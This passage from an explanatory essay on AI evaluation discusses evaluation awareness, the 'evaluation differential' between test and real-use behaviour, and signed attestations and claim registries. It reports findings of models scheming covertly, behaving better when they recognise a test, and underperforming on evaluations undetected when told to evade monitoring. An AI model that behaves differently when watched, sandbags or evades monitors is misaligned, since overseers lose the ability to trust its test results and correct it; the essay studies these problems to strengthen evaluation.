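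These figures measure how well a model can spot a test when asked, but the same model may never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. The transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one provider's traffic.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' saying they are being tested has little effect on what they do. But *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found internal signs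 of recognition in about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use),

where *P* is how often the model shows some behaviour in each setting. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it does so in at most 10% of real use. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. Repeating the same test a thousand times wouldn't reveal this, because a model that behaves well only in tests can have the same score as one that behaves well everywhere.

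This problem weakens some claims more than others. If a model did something dangerous in a test, it is clearly able to do it. The claim "Tern 2 refused 448 of 500 requests in Plover's test" also remains true, but "Tern 2 refuses about 90% of harmful requests" needs evidence from ordinary use as well.

A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might deliberately do badly. OpenAI found that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection. This doesn't establish that the model underperforms without such instructions. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

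When a model appears to recognise that it is being tested, an evaluator can limit what it signs, whereas a TEE would sign the score anyway. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide "substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, given how often the model showed awareness of being evaluated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

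Li and colleagues recommend that developers report a test's results together with how recognisable the test is. Plover could also repeat some of its requests in more ordinary settings, for example by putting a request for help with fraud halfway through a conversation about a mortgage. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the developer shouldn't decide alone what counts as ordinary use, since it could choose settings in which the model does well.

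### A narrow result read as general approval

People misread narrow certificates in other fields too. For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. A fraudulent shop could encrypt its connection as easily as a bank could, so the padlock was no evidence that a site was honest. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023, partly because many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy.

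Sellers can encourage this kind of reading. Reynolds recounts how companies advertised AI tools for legal research as free of *hallucinations*, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, because the tools retrieved material from trusted legal databases. Magesh and colleagues then found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The tools did retrieve material from good databases, but that didn't guarantee that their answers were accurate.

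A badge reading "Independently tested by Plover" could mislead the bank's staff in the same way, because they might assume that Plover had examined privacy, accuracy and compliance with lending rules. To prevent this, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a report that prints the original claim next to a restricted one. The original claim might be "Tern 2 is safe for business use". The restricted claim would be that on 2 April Tern 2 refused 448 of 500 single-message requests for help with crimes, and that Plover did not test long conversations or financial advice. A badge has no room for the restricted claim, and readers of the report would still have to notice how much weaker it is than the original.

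### Do attestations protect weak tests or expose them?

Attestation could make these problems worse. A poor test looks more rigorous with a signature, a log entry and a hardware statement, even though its questions are no better. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a similar danger, because a developer could use its vocabulary to give the appearance of careful auditing, or apply the method only to convenient claims.

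On the other hand, critics can examine a weak test more easily when a record ties it to particular questions, settings and a model version. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a public *claim registry*, where each claim in a system card has its own identifier and a link to its evidence. A later auditor could then narrow one claim without waiting for the developer to rewrite the card. *Evaluation Cards* provides some evidence that such records help critics. The disagreements it counted between evaluators became visible only after scattered results were put into comparable records.

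A verified result can still mislead if the developer chooses which results go on record. A signed record of the winning candidate's 59% doesn't show how the other 19 candidates scored. If the developer can look at all 20 scores before choosing one to attest, the signature mainly adds authority to a lucky result. If it has to register all 20 tests beforehand, the same signatures make the other scores hard to hide. LMArena's leaderboard had no public register of private tests, so Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of comparisons from the site over three months to find Meta's 27 variants.
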